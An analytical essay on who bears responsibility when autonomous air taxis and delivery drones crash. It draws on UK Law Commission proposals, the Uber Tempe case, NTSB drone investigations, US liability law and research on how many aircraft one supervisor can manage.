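Suppose an air taxi flies with four passengers and nobody able to intervene. If its destination closes, its software sends it to the nearest alternate within range that reports a free landing pad. The manufacturer wrote this function, the company chose the alternates, and the regulator approved the system after thousands of simulated diversions.

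A tank at a chemical works near the destination vertiport starts leaking poisonous gas. The vertiport closes and sends the aircraft an automatic message containing only the word "closed". The nearest alternate is four nautical miles away, directly downwind of the leak, and another is nine nautical miles away, upwind. The staff at the nearer one have fled without changing its status, and the last aircraft there have left, so the data service correctly lists every pad as free. At 120 knots the aircraft could reach the nearer alternate in two minutes and the farther one in four and a half, and it has enough energy to fly for twelve. It flies to the nearer one, lands normally and opens its doors in the gas.

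No part of the aircraft failed, but a pilot would probably have asked why the destination had closed, or a controller would have explained. The pilot might still have made a mistake, but would have had a chance to connect the gas with the wind. Airline law also allows such a conversation to change the plan. Under section 121.627, reproduced by Casemine, a captain may not continue towards an airport if the captain or the dispatcher thinks the flight cannot finish safely there, unless the captain believes that no other course is safer. The rule depends on opinions that people form during the flight.

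The engineers, the company and the regulator each made a real decision about a general rule, but nobody decided to land in the gas. The engineers decided that distance was a good way to choose among usable sites. The company decided that the downwind vertiport was suitable, which it was in clean air. The regulator decided that the evidence for the software was good enough. A supervisor who had accepted the mission intent would have approved a list of alternates without knowing that one of them would fill with gas.

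These people accepted beforehand that the aircraft would choose by distance unless a programmed condition overrode this rule, including in situations they had not imagined. It would therefore be misleading to say that they commanded the landing in advance. They should answer for accepting the rule, and the engineers and the company should answer for its quality.

Much then depends on what they should have foreseen. The chain of events from the leak to the empty pads is easy to miss, but any planner should expect that an alternate will sometimes become dangerous for reasons its data feed does not report. The company could have guarded against this without thinking of gas, for example by using only alternates where staff had confirmed within the last few minutes that it was safe to land. That default would also help in a riot, a flood or a fire. Advance decisions are most useful when they specify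 what the aircraft should do when information is missing, because planners do not have to guess every cause.

### British proposals for aircraft and the law for cars

The British government has to decide how much of this approach to put into aviation law. It asked the Law Commission to review the rules for drones and air taxis, and the commission published its final report on 20 May 2026. The Law Commission's project page, *Aviation autonomy*, says the government must now consider the recommendations. An interim response was due by 20 November 2026, and a full response is due within a year of publication.

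The summary of the Law Commission's final report, *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), recommends keeping a strict line between remotely piloted and autonomous flights. Anyone who can intervene in an uncrewed flight is its remote pilot, even if they hardly ever do so, and on commercial flights should have the responsibilities of an aircraft's commander. A flight is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. If the government allows flights to switch between the two, the commission wants the rules to state who is legally responsible before, during and after the switch.

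A supervisor with an override would therefore be a pilot in the ordinary sense and would not need a theory of command in advance. The theory matters for autonomous flights. British law, like the EU rule it came from, tells a drone company to allocate the pilot's tasks for these flights. The commission thinks this is difficult when no pilot exists to receive them. For drones in the "specific" category, it would instead require the company to use an aircraft that can do the following by itself:

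- keep within the limits and conditions of its authorisation
- avoid crewed aircraft, and stop flying when it may endanger people, animals, property or the environment
- obey the restrictions in particular zones
- follow the company's procedures
- stay away from emergency responders unless they give permission

This change would write the merger of design and operational assurance into law, because the company would meet a pilot's former duties by choosing a suitable machine. The list includes stopping a dangerous flight but no power to break a rule to save a flight. The commission would separately require companies operating remotely piloted air taxis to have procedures for any "reasonably foreseeable emergency". It considers autonomous passenger flights too uncertain for formal recommendations, but broadly favours making the company legally responsible for their overall safety.

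It also discusses a flight supervisor who could not intervene in an autonomous flight but might be responsible for pre-flight checks, safety briefings, seat belts and accident reports. This responsibility in advance is modest and defensible, because it would mainly cover things a person can check before departure.

Road law already divides responsibility in a similar way. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, based on proposals by the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart, requires each self-driving vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, with general responsibility for ensuring that it continues to drive safely and legally. A person in the vehicle who could take over is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives itself. If the vehicle may travel without such a person, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems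 during the journey. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

The Act places more responsibility on the developer than the aviation proposals do. This is partly because airlines have long been licensed companies with safety managers, whereas many cars belong to private owners who could not oversee the software. Under the Act, a car can also count as driving itself while someone watches from a control room, as long as that person is not monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. In aviation, being able to intervene would be enough to make that person a pilot.

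Under the Act, a self-driving car counts as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. Regulators could set a similar standard for aircraft that would cover occasional mistakes. It would not help an aircraft that needs to break a rule on purpose, since an aircraft that never broke a rule, even when it needed to, would fully meet the standard.

Cars can also respond more easily to situations their designers did not foresee, because they can usually slow down and stop. Stopping can be dangerous on a motorway or in front of a fire engine, but it often gives a person time to work out what is wrong. An air taxi can hover only briefly before its battery runs low, and many cargo aircraft cannot hover at all, so an aircraft that meets something unforeseen must keep flying or choose somewhere to land.

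## The objection that supervisors would be blamed for what they cannot control

Whichever of these views the law adopts, the supervisor may still be blamed after a crash. Investigators will find the supervisor's name on the accepted mission intent and a log of the alerts the supervisor was shown, while the engineers who wrote the software may have left the manufacturer years earlier. Critics of multi-aircraft supervision fear that one employee will answer for choices made by a company and its suppliers. Making the supervisor pilot in command increases this risk, and making the company responsible reduces it without removing it, because the supervisor can still be dismissed or prosecuted.

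### The moral crumple zone

The best-known account of this fear is Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology rather than the person. This can happen accidentally or intentionally. She also calls people in this position "liability sponges".

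One of her two main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the staff inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They mistakenly thought too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Less attention went to the managers, who had kept the reactor running for weeks despite repeated trouble with a clogged pipe, and to the designers, who had left the staff without the reading they needed.

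Elish accepts that the control-room staff's actions made the accident worse. She objects that the public story concentrated on them, while people with as much or more control over the plant received less attention. The objection is about how people divide blame, so it can hold even where the person at the screen made a mistake.

The staff at Three Mile Island took the blame for intervening badly. A supervisor without manual controls has fewer opportunities to do that, which is a benefit of the design. Such a supervisor is more likely to be accused of watching an accident develop and doing nothing. A jury that sees a recording of the screen may find that accusation convincing, even if the supervisor could not have done anything that would have reached the aircraft in time.

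A company's own safety analysis can show whether a supervisor is there to prevent accidents or to absorb blame. If the company relies in its analysis on the supervisor to notice a closed vertiport and divert the aircraft, the supervisor has a real task and can fairly be held responsible for it. But if the company assumes that the supervisor will contribute nothing during a collision-avoidance manoeuvre, and its manual still makes the supervisor responsible for the result, the supervisor's only role in that situation is to protect the company from blame.

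### Control and knowledge

Philosophers commonly hold that a person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or could have found out, what was happening. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused people who acted under outside force or in ignorance of the facts.

In the earlier scenario with three air taxis, the supervisor knows that A and B are in trouble but has no command that could help them in time. The supervisor could easily divert C but may not have noticed that its pad is blocked.

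The conditions apply separately to a person's conduct and to its consequences. Suppose the supervisor was reading a novel when A's alert appeared, and A then hit the other aircraft, which no command could have prevented. The supervisor deserves blame for reading on duty, which was easy to avoid, but not for the collision. This distinction is hard to maintain after a fatal accident, because the novel is the most vivid detail. The fear of unfair blame is strongest in such cases, where the supervisor did something wrong that did not affect the outcome.

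### What pilots' unions want

Pilots' unions argue mostly about safety, but what they ask for would also affect who is blamed. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) has the most direct position on how many aircraft one pilot may operate. In *Safe small commercial unmanned aircraft operating rules*, it asks regulators to prohibit a remote pilot from operating more than one unmanned aircraft at a time, with an exception. IFALPA also wants every unmanned aircraft to have, at all times, a trained and qualified person in command with "an independent safety mandate". It told an ICAO audience that unmanned aircraft must respond as quickly as crewed ones and that lost links must be extremely rare. In another presentation, IFALPA opposed letting autonomous aircraft into common airspace because it does not think technology can replace a pilot on board in complex situations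 where time is short.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents airline pilots in the United States and Canada, has campaigned mainly against removing pilots from airliners. ALPA's *Multiplying Engagement* (2026) describes "Safety Starts with 2", a campaign it launched in March 2023 with IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association (ECA). The unions argue that a second pilot provides redundancy and shared judgement, and they accuse manufacturers of putting profit first. ALPA's president, writing in Fortune (2024), cited a survey commissioned by the union in which nearly 80% of US adults said that remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe. ALPA does not oppose uncrewed aircraft as such, and its white paper (ALPA, 2015) supported their efficient development while warning of many unsolved safety problems.

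*FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025), a comment on proposed Part 108 by TTD, a federation of transport unions, endorses ALPA's submission. The federation wants remote pilots to have training and certification equivalent to those of commercial pilots, because many of a pilot's responsibilities stay with the person on the ground. It objects to the FAA's proposal of five hours of supervised flight experience, and says the minimum for other commercial operations is 25 hours of revenue flying with a check pilot. Better training would help a supervisor choose well between commands, but it would not give the supervisor more commands or restore a lost link.

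African Pilot (2025) reports that IFALPA and the ECA do not support having one air traffic controller handle several airports at the same time from a remote tower. They say the practice lacks scientific validation, particularly on workload and communication, but they accept a controller managing several airports one after another. The ECA might apply the same reasoning to supervisors of autonomous aircraft, who could then look after many flights in a shift but only one at a time. This is an inference from a position about controllers, who do not command aircraft.

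The unions would give each pilot more control, by assigning them only one aircraft and the means to manage it. The pilot would remain fully responsible and could still be blamed. Companies that want fewer pilots per aircraft have to reduce what the supervisor is responsible for instead. The unions' solution is simpler and probably fairer to the pilot, but it gives up most of the savings that make remote supervision attractive. The unions also have an interest in this solution, since one pilot per aircraft means more jobs for their members.

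### Replies to the objection

Defenders of supervisor responsibility can answer that supervisors accept the job knowing its limits. Wisk's supervisors would learn in training that they cannot hand-fly the aircraft and cannot command it if the link is lost. An airline captain likewise accepts a flight knowing that an engine might fail. Few people would call that unfair, because we hold the captain responsible for how they respond to the failure, not for the failure itself.

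This reply works fairly well for the missing controls, which are a permanent part of the design that anyone can understand before taking the job, and for the ordinary consequences of a lost link. It does not work for faults the supervisor had no way to discover, such as an error in a software update installed the night before. Agreeing to a job with known limits also does not mean accepting blame whenever those limits cause an accident. Consent justifies a duty to follow the procedures and explain what happened, which is much less than guilt for the result.

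The power to refuse a flight answers a different part of the objection. A supervisor who can see before take-off that a route has poor radio coverage, or that two other flights are already heading into a storm, can decline the third. Refusal is the best protection against overload because it works before the supervisor's attention runs out. It helps little when trouble appears after the supervisor has accepted the flight. C's pad was clear at that point, and so, presumably, was the airspace ahead of A. The value of refusal also depends on the employer. If a company dismisses supervisors who refuse more than a few flights a month, we can learn little about their judgement from the flights they accept.

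A third reply is that a supervisor can be at fault for an earlier choice. Aristotle mentions a law that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, since the offender could have chosen not to drink. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace responsibility for an act the person could not avoid to an earlier one the person could have avoided. A supervisor who accepted a fourth aircraft while already struggling with three might have been unable to save any of them ten minutes later, but would still be at fault for accepting it.

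Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice covers lapses of attention better than the other replies do, and it can also cover a lost link if the supervisor ignored a warning about the radio. But it must stop at choices whose risks the supervisor could foresee. Otherwise, one could trace every accident back to the supervisor's decision to apply for the job. Tracing also leads to other people's choices, because if the supervisor should have refused a fourth aircraft, somebody at the company should not have offered it.

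Together, the replies justify blaming a supervisor for accepting a flight they should have refused, neglecting a procedure or allowing an avoidable distraction. They do not answer the objection for a supervisor who accepted a reasonable flight, paid attention and followed the procedures, but whose aircraft crashed because of a hidden fault or an event that left no time to respond. Whether such supervisors have much to fear depends on how investigators and courts treat them.

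### The Uber test car in Tempe

No court has yet tried the supervisor of a fleet of air taxis. The nearest well-known case involves a self-driving car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. When Elish published her article, she could report only that Vasquez might face criminal charges.

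The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, issued its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian and did not correctly predict her path. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had switched off the manufacturer's built-in emergency braking. It had also cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier. The NTSB found that Vasquez was looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

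The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor both the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk as contributing factors.

In March 2019 a county prosecutor, Sheila Polk, announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. But in 2020 a grand jury charged its employee, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

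The Tempe crash supports part of Elish's argument. Investigators found serious failings at Uber, but only Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, received a criminal sentence. The crash is still a poor example of blame without control, because she had a steering wheel, a brake pedal, one vehicle to watch and, according to the NTSB, probably enough time to react. Research on vigilance helps to explain why people lose concentration in such jobs. That counts against a company that relies on their concentration, but the difficulty of concentrating did not leave Vasquez powerless. The supervisor of aircraft A would have had two other aircraft to watch and no controls for flying any of the three. A prosecutor who treated the two cases alike would be ignoring the main facts that made Vasquez's conduct criminal.

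### What drone investigators have said about the people on duty

Investigations of drone accidents are closer to the supervisor's work. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. The first drone's battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt. Amazon paused its flights near Phoenix and resumed them two days later, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025).

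A copy of the NTSB's factual report on the first collision, on the research site NTSB Reports (2025), explains how the crane went unnoticed. Amazon's procedure required ground crews to scan the surrounding area from a rooftop each morning and again around midday. That day they did the morning scan at about 6:58 and saw no obstruction. The crane's crew raised it between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone left the delivery centre at 9:47, in clear weather and calm air, on a route about 200 feet above the ground, and struck the crane's boom less than two minutes later.

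The report describes the ground crews and the crane worker but does not mention a remote pilot or supervisor, and it gives no probable cause. On these facts, it would be hard to blame whoever was supervising the first drone. The company had decided how often to scan for new obstacles, so a crane could stand beside the route for hours before the next scan.

It is harder to say whether the person on duty was at fault for the second collision. According to the NTSB text reproduced by Adam Report (2025), the second drone left at 9:56, more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. Holding a drone on the ground is about the simplest thing a supervisor could do, and seven minutes is far longer than the 15 seconds assumed for aircraft A. If a supervisor saw that the first drone had vanished and let the second take off on the same route, they would share the fault. If Amazon's system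 did not show the loss clearly, or the company gave nobody the job of stopping the next launch, the fault would lie with the company. Investigators need to establish what appeared on the screens during those seven minutes and who had the authority to act on it.

In another Amazon case, the NTSB did not name any person in its finding of probable cause. After an MK30 drone crashed at Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024, the agency gave the cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to a copy of the record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) explains that the sensors had mistaken rain for the ground, so the drone shut down its propellers more than 200 feet up. No supervisor could have restarted them in time.

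The NTSB does not always separate the machine from the pilot so clearly. In its report on another unmanned aircraft, which hit an obstacle during its initial climb, the NTSB (2025) attributed the accident to the unmanned system's failure to clear the obstacle, but it also listed "Aircraft control - Pilot" among its findings, under personnel issues. That label makes sense for a pilot who steers by hand, but if investigators kept using it for people who only approve routes, their statistics would include more and more errors wrongly attributed to pilots.

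The clearest finding against an individual concerns a drone light show. On 21 December 2024, one remote pilot in command was in charge of 500 small drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, under an FAA waiver. Some of the drones collided soon after take-off, and one flew into the crowd and hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. That drone had been in the air for less than a minute, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

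The mistakes came before take-off. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) reports that the show's centre point was about five metres out of place in the software and its heading was off by about seven degrees, which together moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. Twelve days earlier, the company, Sky Elements, had cut the safety buffer of its geofence, the virtual boundary around the show, from five metres to one. The pilot had not changed the setting on his laptop, so the drones could stray farther than the new standard allowed. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show correctly over the launch site.

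Once the drones began to collide, the pilot had lost control of 43 of them and had few good options. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* records his explanation that pausing the show would have taken several steps and disturbed the planned flight paths, so he judged it safest to let the rest continue. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further incident. The probable cause reported by WFTV concerns the set-up, when he still had full control, and not his decision to continue. This is an example of tracing, and it seems fair to him on the facts.

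It is less clear that the formal finding fairly reflects everyone else's responsibility. The pilot told investigators that "another 5–10 minutes of pushback" and one more run through his checklist might have made the difference. Sky Elements later proposed allowing more time on site to reduce time pressure, and it now requires two certified pilots at every show and independent verification of the settings. These changes suggest the company had left too much to one hurried person. WFTV says the investigators also found insufficient oversight, so they did not ignore the company, but someone who reads only the probable cause will remember the pilot's role.

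Many accidents will produce no official finding. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the agency declined to examine an incident that caused only minor damage. In such cases the company's internal inquiry may be the only one, and a supervisor who disagrees with it has no official report to cite. The NTSB is investigating a more recent crash, in which an Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage near Detroit (Betz, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, 2026; Aviation Week, *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*, 2026).

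### Aircraft A and B under US law

Suppose aircraft A and B from the scenario both crash. A climbs to avoid the light aircraft but hits it anyway. B flies its whole route without a link and lands on a van that has stopped on the landing pad. US rules do not yet fully cover such flights, so assume the FAA has licensed the supervisor as a pilot, accepted them as pilot in command of both aircraft, and applied the existing rules for commercial flights.

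The FAA could first suspend or revoke the supervisor's licence. To do so, it must show that the supervisor broke a rule, such as the ban in section 91.13 on operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly in a way that endangers others. It need not show that the breach caused a crash. A supervisor who was watching A closely and had no useful command to send was not careless, so inability to intervene is a good defence. It is a much weaker defence for the supervisor with the novel, because the FAA can object to the inattention itself.

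With B, the FAA would look at what the supervisor did before and after the link failed. Nobody can fault the supervisor for not sending a command that could not arrive, but the FAA could still object if the supervisor had accepted the flight despite a known radio fault, or had not telephoned the controllers when the procedures required it.

The supervisor might also argue that someone else was responsible for the task that went wrong. The NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals as well as investigating accidents, recognised a narrow version of this defence in *Administrator v. Fay* (1992). A pilot in command does not commit a violation if the task was someone else's, the pilot had no separate duty or ability to check the information, and the pilot had no reason to doubt the other person's work. The defence would apply to a supervisor who relied on a vertiport manager's report that B's pad was clear.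 It is uncertain whether it extends to reliance on software, since the NTSB developed it for tasks divided among people.

The FAA can impose civil penalties, which are fines for breaking the rules, on companies as well as individuals. The company could face one for giving the supervisor more aircraft than its approval allowed, or for flying B with a radio that needed repair. The supervisor's inability to intervene would not help the company, because the breach took place before either aircraft was in trouble. Each flight can also count as a separate violation, so a bad procedure used on fifty flights could cost the company far more than one supervisor's mistake.

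Families of the dead and injured would sue for damages, mostly under state law. Congress does not allow them to use the NTSB's conclusions about cause as evidence, so they would have to prove fault with other evidence. An employer is generally liable for its staff's negligence in the course of their work. If the supervisor carelessly failed to warn the vertiport manager that B was coming, the company would have to pay for the harm that a warning would have prevented. The families could sue the supervisor too, but they would usually pursue the company and its insurer, which have more money.

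If the supervisor could not have prevented the accident, that claim fails because the company has no employee's negligence to answer for. The victims can then argue that the company itself was negligent, for example by assigning too many aircraft to one person or by sending B to a pad that nobody was watching. The supervisor's powerlessness supports this argument because it shows that the company had put nobody in a position to prevent the accident. A few states also make an aircraft's owner pay for some damage on the ground without proof of fault. In A's case, the families could also sue the federal government if a controller's negligence had brought the two aircraft together.

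Product liability concerns defects in the aircraft. For a defective design, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. A's victims might show that a different avoidance program would have turned the aircraft instead of making it climb. B's victims might argue that the manufacturer should have installed an onboard sensor to detect obstacles on the pad. The manufacturer could reply that it had told the company to keep the pad clear, but it could hardly blame a supervisor who could not act because of its own design. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court held that FAA approval of a design did not prevent a design claim under state law.

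In most states, criminal negligence requires a gross departure from the care that a reasonable person would take, so an ordinary mistake is not enough. Inability is close to a complete defence against an accusation of failing to act. Under the Model Penal Code, on which many states have based their criminal laws, a person can be guilty of an omission only if they were physically capable of the missing act. A supervisor could not have sent B a command, and would have needed impossibly fast reactions to save A, so neither omission should support a conviction. Vasquez could not have used this defence, because she was able to brake.

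The defence does not cover decisions that the supervisor made freely before the emergency. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court held that prosecutors could charge a driver who had killed four children during an epileptic seizure, because he knew that he was subject to seizures and chose to drive alone. Similarly, a supervisor might know that B's radio had failed twice that morning, hide this from the company and accept another flight with passengers. A court could convict that supervisor for accepting the flight, even though nobody on the ground could have stopped B from landing on the van.

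## How many aircraft one person can supervise

Making the supervisor pilot in command is reasonable only if a person with several aircraft can notice a problem on one of them and act in time. If supervisors usually can't, the case for holding the company responsible is much stronger. Regulators have approved specific ratios of aircraft to supervisors for particular drone companies, but each approval is a judgement about one operation and does not measure how well people perform. Researchers have tried to find the limit with formulas, computer models and simulators.

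### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots one person can manage. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) estimates it from two average times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to restore its performance.

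Suppose a supervisor has just dealt with one aircraft, which can now do without attention for a period NT. During that period the supervisor can deal with other aircraft one after another, and NT/IT of them fit in before the first needs attention again. Adding the first aircraft gives

*N = NT/IT + 1.*

An air taxi that needs two minutes of attention once an hour can be left alone for the other 58 minutes, so N = 58/2 + 1 = 30. Supervising 30 aircraft would take the full hour and leave no free time, so the formula gives an upper bound, not a safe working number. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy for more than 70% of the time. In this example, a 70% limit allows 42 minutes of work an hour, which is enough for 21 aircraft.

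The result also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Crandall and colleagues point out that a lower standard allows a longer neglect time. A parcel company that tolerates late deliveries can leave a waiting drone alone for longer than a company that promises punctuality, so the formula gives it more drones per person, even with the same drones and staff. For safety, the standard should reflect how long an aircraft in trouble can wait, which may be much less than the average.

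Aircraft at different stages of flight have different neglect times. Crandall and colleagues extend the idea to mixed teams by checking whether each robot can be left alone for long enough while the person deals with the rest. An air taxi on its final approach might need attention again within three minutes, which leaves time for only one two-minute interaction with another aircraft. The supervisor could not count on helping two other aircraft before returning to the air taxi, even if both could normally fly for an hour without help.

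Early experiments suggested limits much lower than 30. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that when people directed simulated robots in a search task, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, although the experimenters expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

### The correction for waiting time

The basic formula assumes that the person notices every problem at once and is always free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell corrected this by adding waiting time, WT:

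*N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.*

An aircraft may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs help. If each air taxi in the example waited one minute for each of these reasons, the estimate would fall from 30 to 58/(2 + 2) + 1, or about 15.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulator. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four highly automated military drones. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. They each had one of four versions of a planning aid, ranging from a plain table of times to software that carried out some actions by itself. Boeing, the US Office of Naval Research and the research organisation Mitre partly funded the study.

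Including the delays reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning aid. Most of the waiting time came from problems that nobody had noticed, which accounted for 63% of it in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Queues behind other drones accounted for less. Waiting time here includes the time the participant spent working out a solution. If the same reductions applied to the air taxi example, the bound of 30 would fall to between 10 and 19.

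That range is only an illustration, because only three people used each version of the aid, and each supervised four drones. Waiting time grows as a supervisor takes on more drones, so the delays measured with four may underestimate those with 15. Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected formula as a more cautious upper limit and warn against applying their figures to other kinds of work.

### When two aircraft need attention at once

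Averages do not show how often a supervisor will face two problems together. In the same example, each aircraft needs attention for two minutes in every 60, so at a random moment the chance that a particular aircraft needs it is 1/30. When a new event occurs on one of N aircraft, the chance that at least one of the others already needs attention is

*P = 1 − (29/30)^(N − 1).*

With three aircraft, this is about 7%. With twenty, it is about 47%.

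| Aircraft | Total attention needed per hour | Chance that a new event overlaps with another | Overlapping events per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 minutes | 7% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 10 minutes | 13% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | 26% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 40 minutes | 47% | 9.5 |
| 30 | 60 minutes | 63% | 19 |

A supervisor with three aircraft would meet an overlap about once every five hours, and a supervisor with twenty would meet one about every six minutes. Overlaps become nearly fifty times as frequent with less than seven times as many aircraft, because each added aircraft's events can overlap with those of every other aircraft. The overlap rates for large fleets are slightly too low, since an aircraft in a queue needs attention for longer than two minutes.

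Most overlaps would be harmless. If the supervisor is partway through a two-minute task, the second aircraft waits about one minute on average. In the earlier scenario, the air taxi with a blocked landing pad could wait that long, but the one avoiding a collision could not. The dangerous decisions are those that are too complicated for the automation but cannot wait until the supervisor is free.

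### Storms and network outages

The overlap calculation assumes the aircraft are independent, so trouble on one does not make trouble on another more likely. If so, five or more of twenty aircraft would need attention at once only about 0.04% of the time.

The assumption fails when a storm reaches all the aircraft together. Suppose that twenty aircraft still need 40 minutes of attention in total during an hour, but they all need it at the same time. The supervisor can help the first aircraft at once, but the last waits 38 minutes. The average workload is the same as before, so the basic formula would still allow 30 aircraft.

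When a network fails, every aircraft using it loses its command link at the same time. The supervisor then has to telephone controllers, who may be responsible for different parts of the airspace and may all want to know what the aircraft near them will do. When the network returns, each aircraft may need a new decision about its route or landing site. Average workload measured over quiet weeks would barely reflect an hour like this.

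Aircraft can also depend on one another even when nothing has failed. Crandall and colleagues count robots as independent only if the performance of one does not depend on another and they cannot do each other's jobs. Two air taxis heading for the same vertiport are not independent by this definition, because if the supervisor diverts the first to the last free pad nearby, the second can no longer use it. The supervisor has to plan for both aircraft together, which may take longer than handling each separately.

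A company can reduce some of these risks by making sure each supervisor's aircraft use different networks or fly in different weather. But a supervisor whose aircraft are spread over a wide area may have to deal with more controllers and local conditions, which makes each interaction longer.

### The test with Wing's pilots

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports the test with professional pilots that used the largest numbers of aircraft. Oregon State University carried out the study with Wing, the drone-delivery company, which provided the simulator, display, pilots and training facility. The Universities Space Research Association supported the study with an award.

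The researchers tested seven of Wing's pilots in command on simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth, but excluded one because the simulator settings were incorrect. Each of the other six worked two one-hour sessions. In the first, some pilots oversaw an average of about 27 drones from ten launch sites, while the others oversaw an average of about 31 from 24 sites. In the second, all six had 24 sites and an average of 76 drones, with a peak of 96. In each session, one crewed aircraft passed through the area, then two did so at once, and finally the weather turned bad.

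The researchers used heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more means overload. Average workload was 28.5 and 29.4 for the two smaller fleets and 29.2 for the larger one. They also asked the pilots questions to test situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The pilots answered 93% correctly with the smaller fleets and 96% with the larger one. Adams and colleagues conclude that these results "debunk the traditional theory" that adding aircraft harms a pilot's performance.

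The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. Every pilot saw the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice with the same displays and sequence of events. Practice may have hidden some of the effect of the additional drones. The researchers attribute the better answers partly to learning.

The overall scores also hide how poorly pilots did on the event that required action. Two of the three questions in each period asked whether the pilot expected the system's status or operability to change in the next few minutes, and the correct answer was nearly always "no". After the weather worsened, "no" was correct only once the pilot had paused deliveries. In the first session, four of the six pilots gave a wrong answer more than two minutes after the change, and three were still wrong more than five minutes after it. Adams and colleagues attribute the delays mainly to pilots not noticing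 the new weather report, although the researchers had told most of the pilots roughly when to expect one.

The pilots' powers matter even more. Wing's system lets a pilot pause all new departures or order drones to land immediately. The researchers left the landing order out of the study because it is very rare and would have made the results more variable. Pausing departures is a single action that takes the same effort for 76 drones as for 27. The pilots also directed nearly half of their recorded glances at the display of crewed aircraft and about a fifth at Wing's display. For most of the session they were watching the airspace around the fleet, and a larger fleet added little to that task.

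The study therefore supports having one pilot supervise many well-automated delivery drones in routine flight, where most of the pilot's decisions concern the whole fleet. It gives little support for having one person supervise even ten air taxis if each may need its own decision about where to land. A second phase is meant to vary factors that the researchers expect to affect performance, such as the size and geography of the area. Adams presented the first phase's results to a NASA-led working group in July 2025, according to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025).

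### What computer models can add

Adams and colleagues also built a computer model of the pilots' workload and ran it with the average fleet sizes from the Wing test. They assumed that the workload of monitoring would grow more slowly than the number of drones, according to

*w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n),*

where *w* is the workload of monitoring *n* drones and *a* is the workload of monitoring one. Going from 27 drones to 76 would then increase the monitoring workload by only about a fifth. With the other tasks included, the model predicted average scores of 78 and 92, well into overload, while the measured averages were all near 29. The researchers blame the limitations of the modelling tool and the lack of suitable models for this kind of work.

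The mismatch is relevant to *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), the final report of ASSURE's A26 project. ASSURE is a group of universities that studies uncrewed aircraft for the FAA, which sponsored the project. Researchers from Oregon State, Drexel and Kansas State universities, including Adams and Sanchez, modelled one person supervising up to 100 independent delivery drones, and another supervising up to 11 drones that worked together to light controlled fires along a ridge. They had also planned to test people in a simulator, but in 2021 they dropped that task and expanded the modelling instead.

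The project's models can show which events are worth testing, but the overestimate of workload in the Wing study is a good reason not to use them to set a maximum number of aircraft. A model could just as easily miss a source of delay and underestimate the workload.

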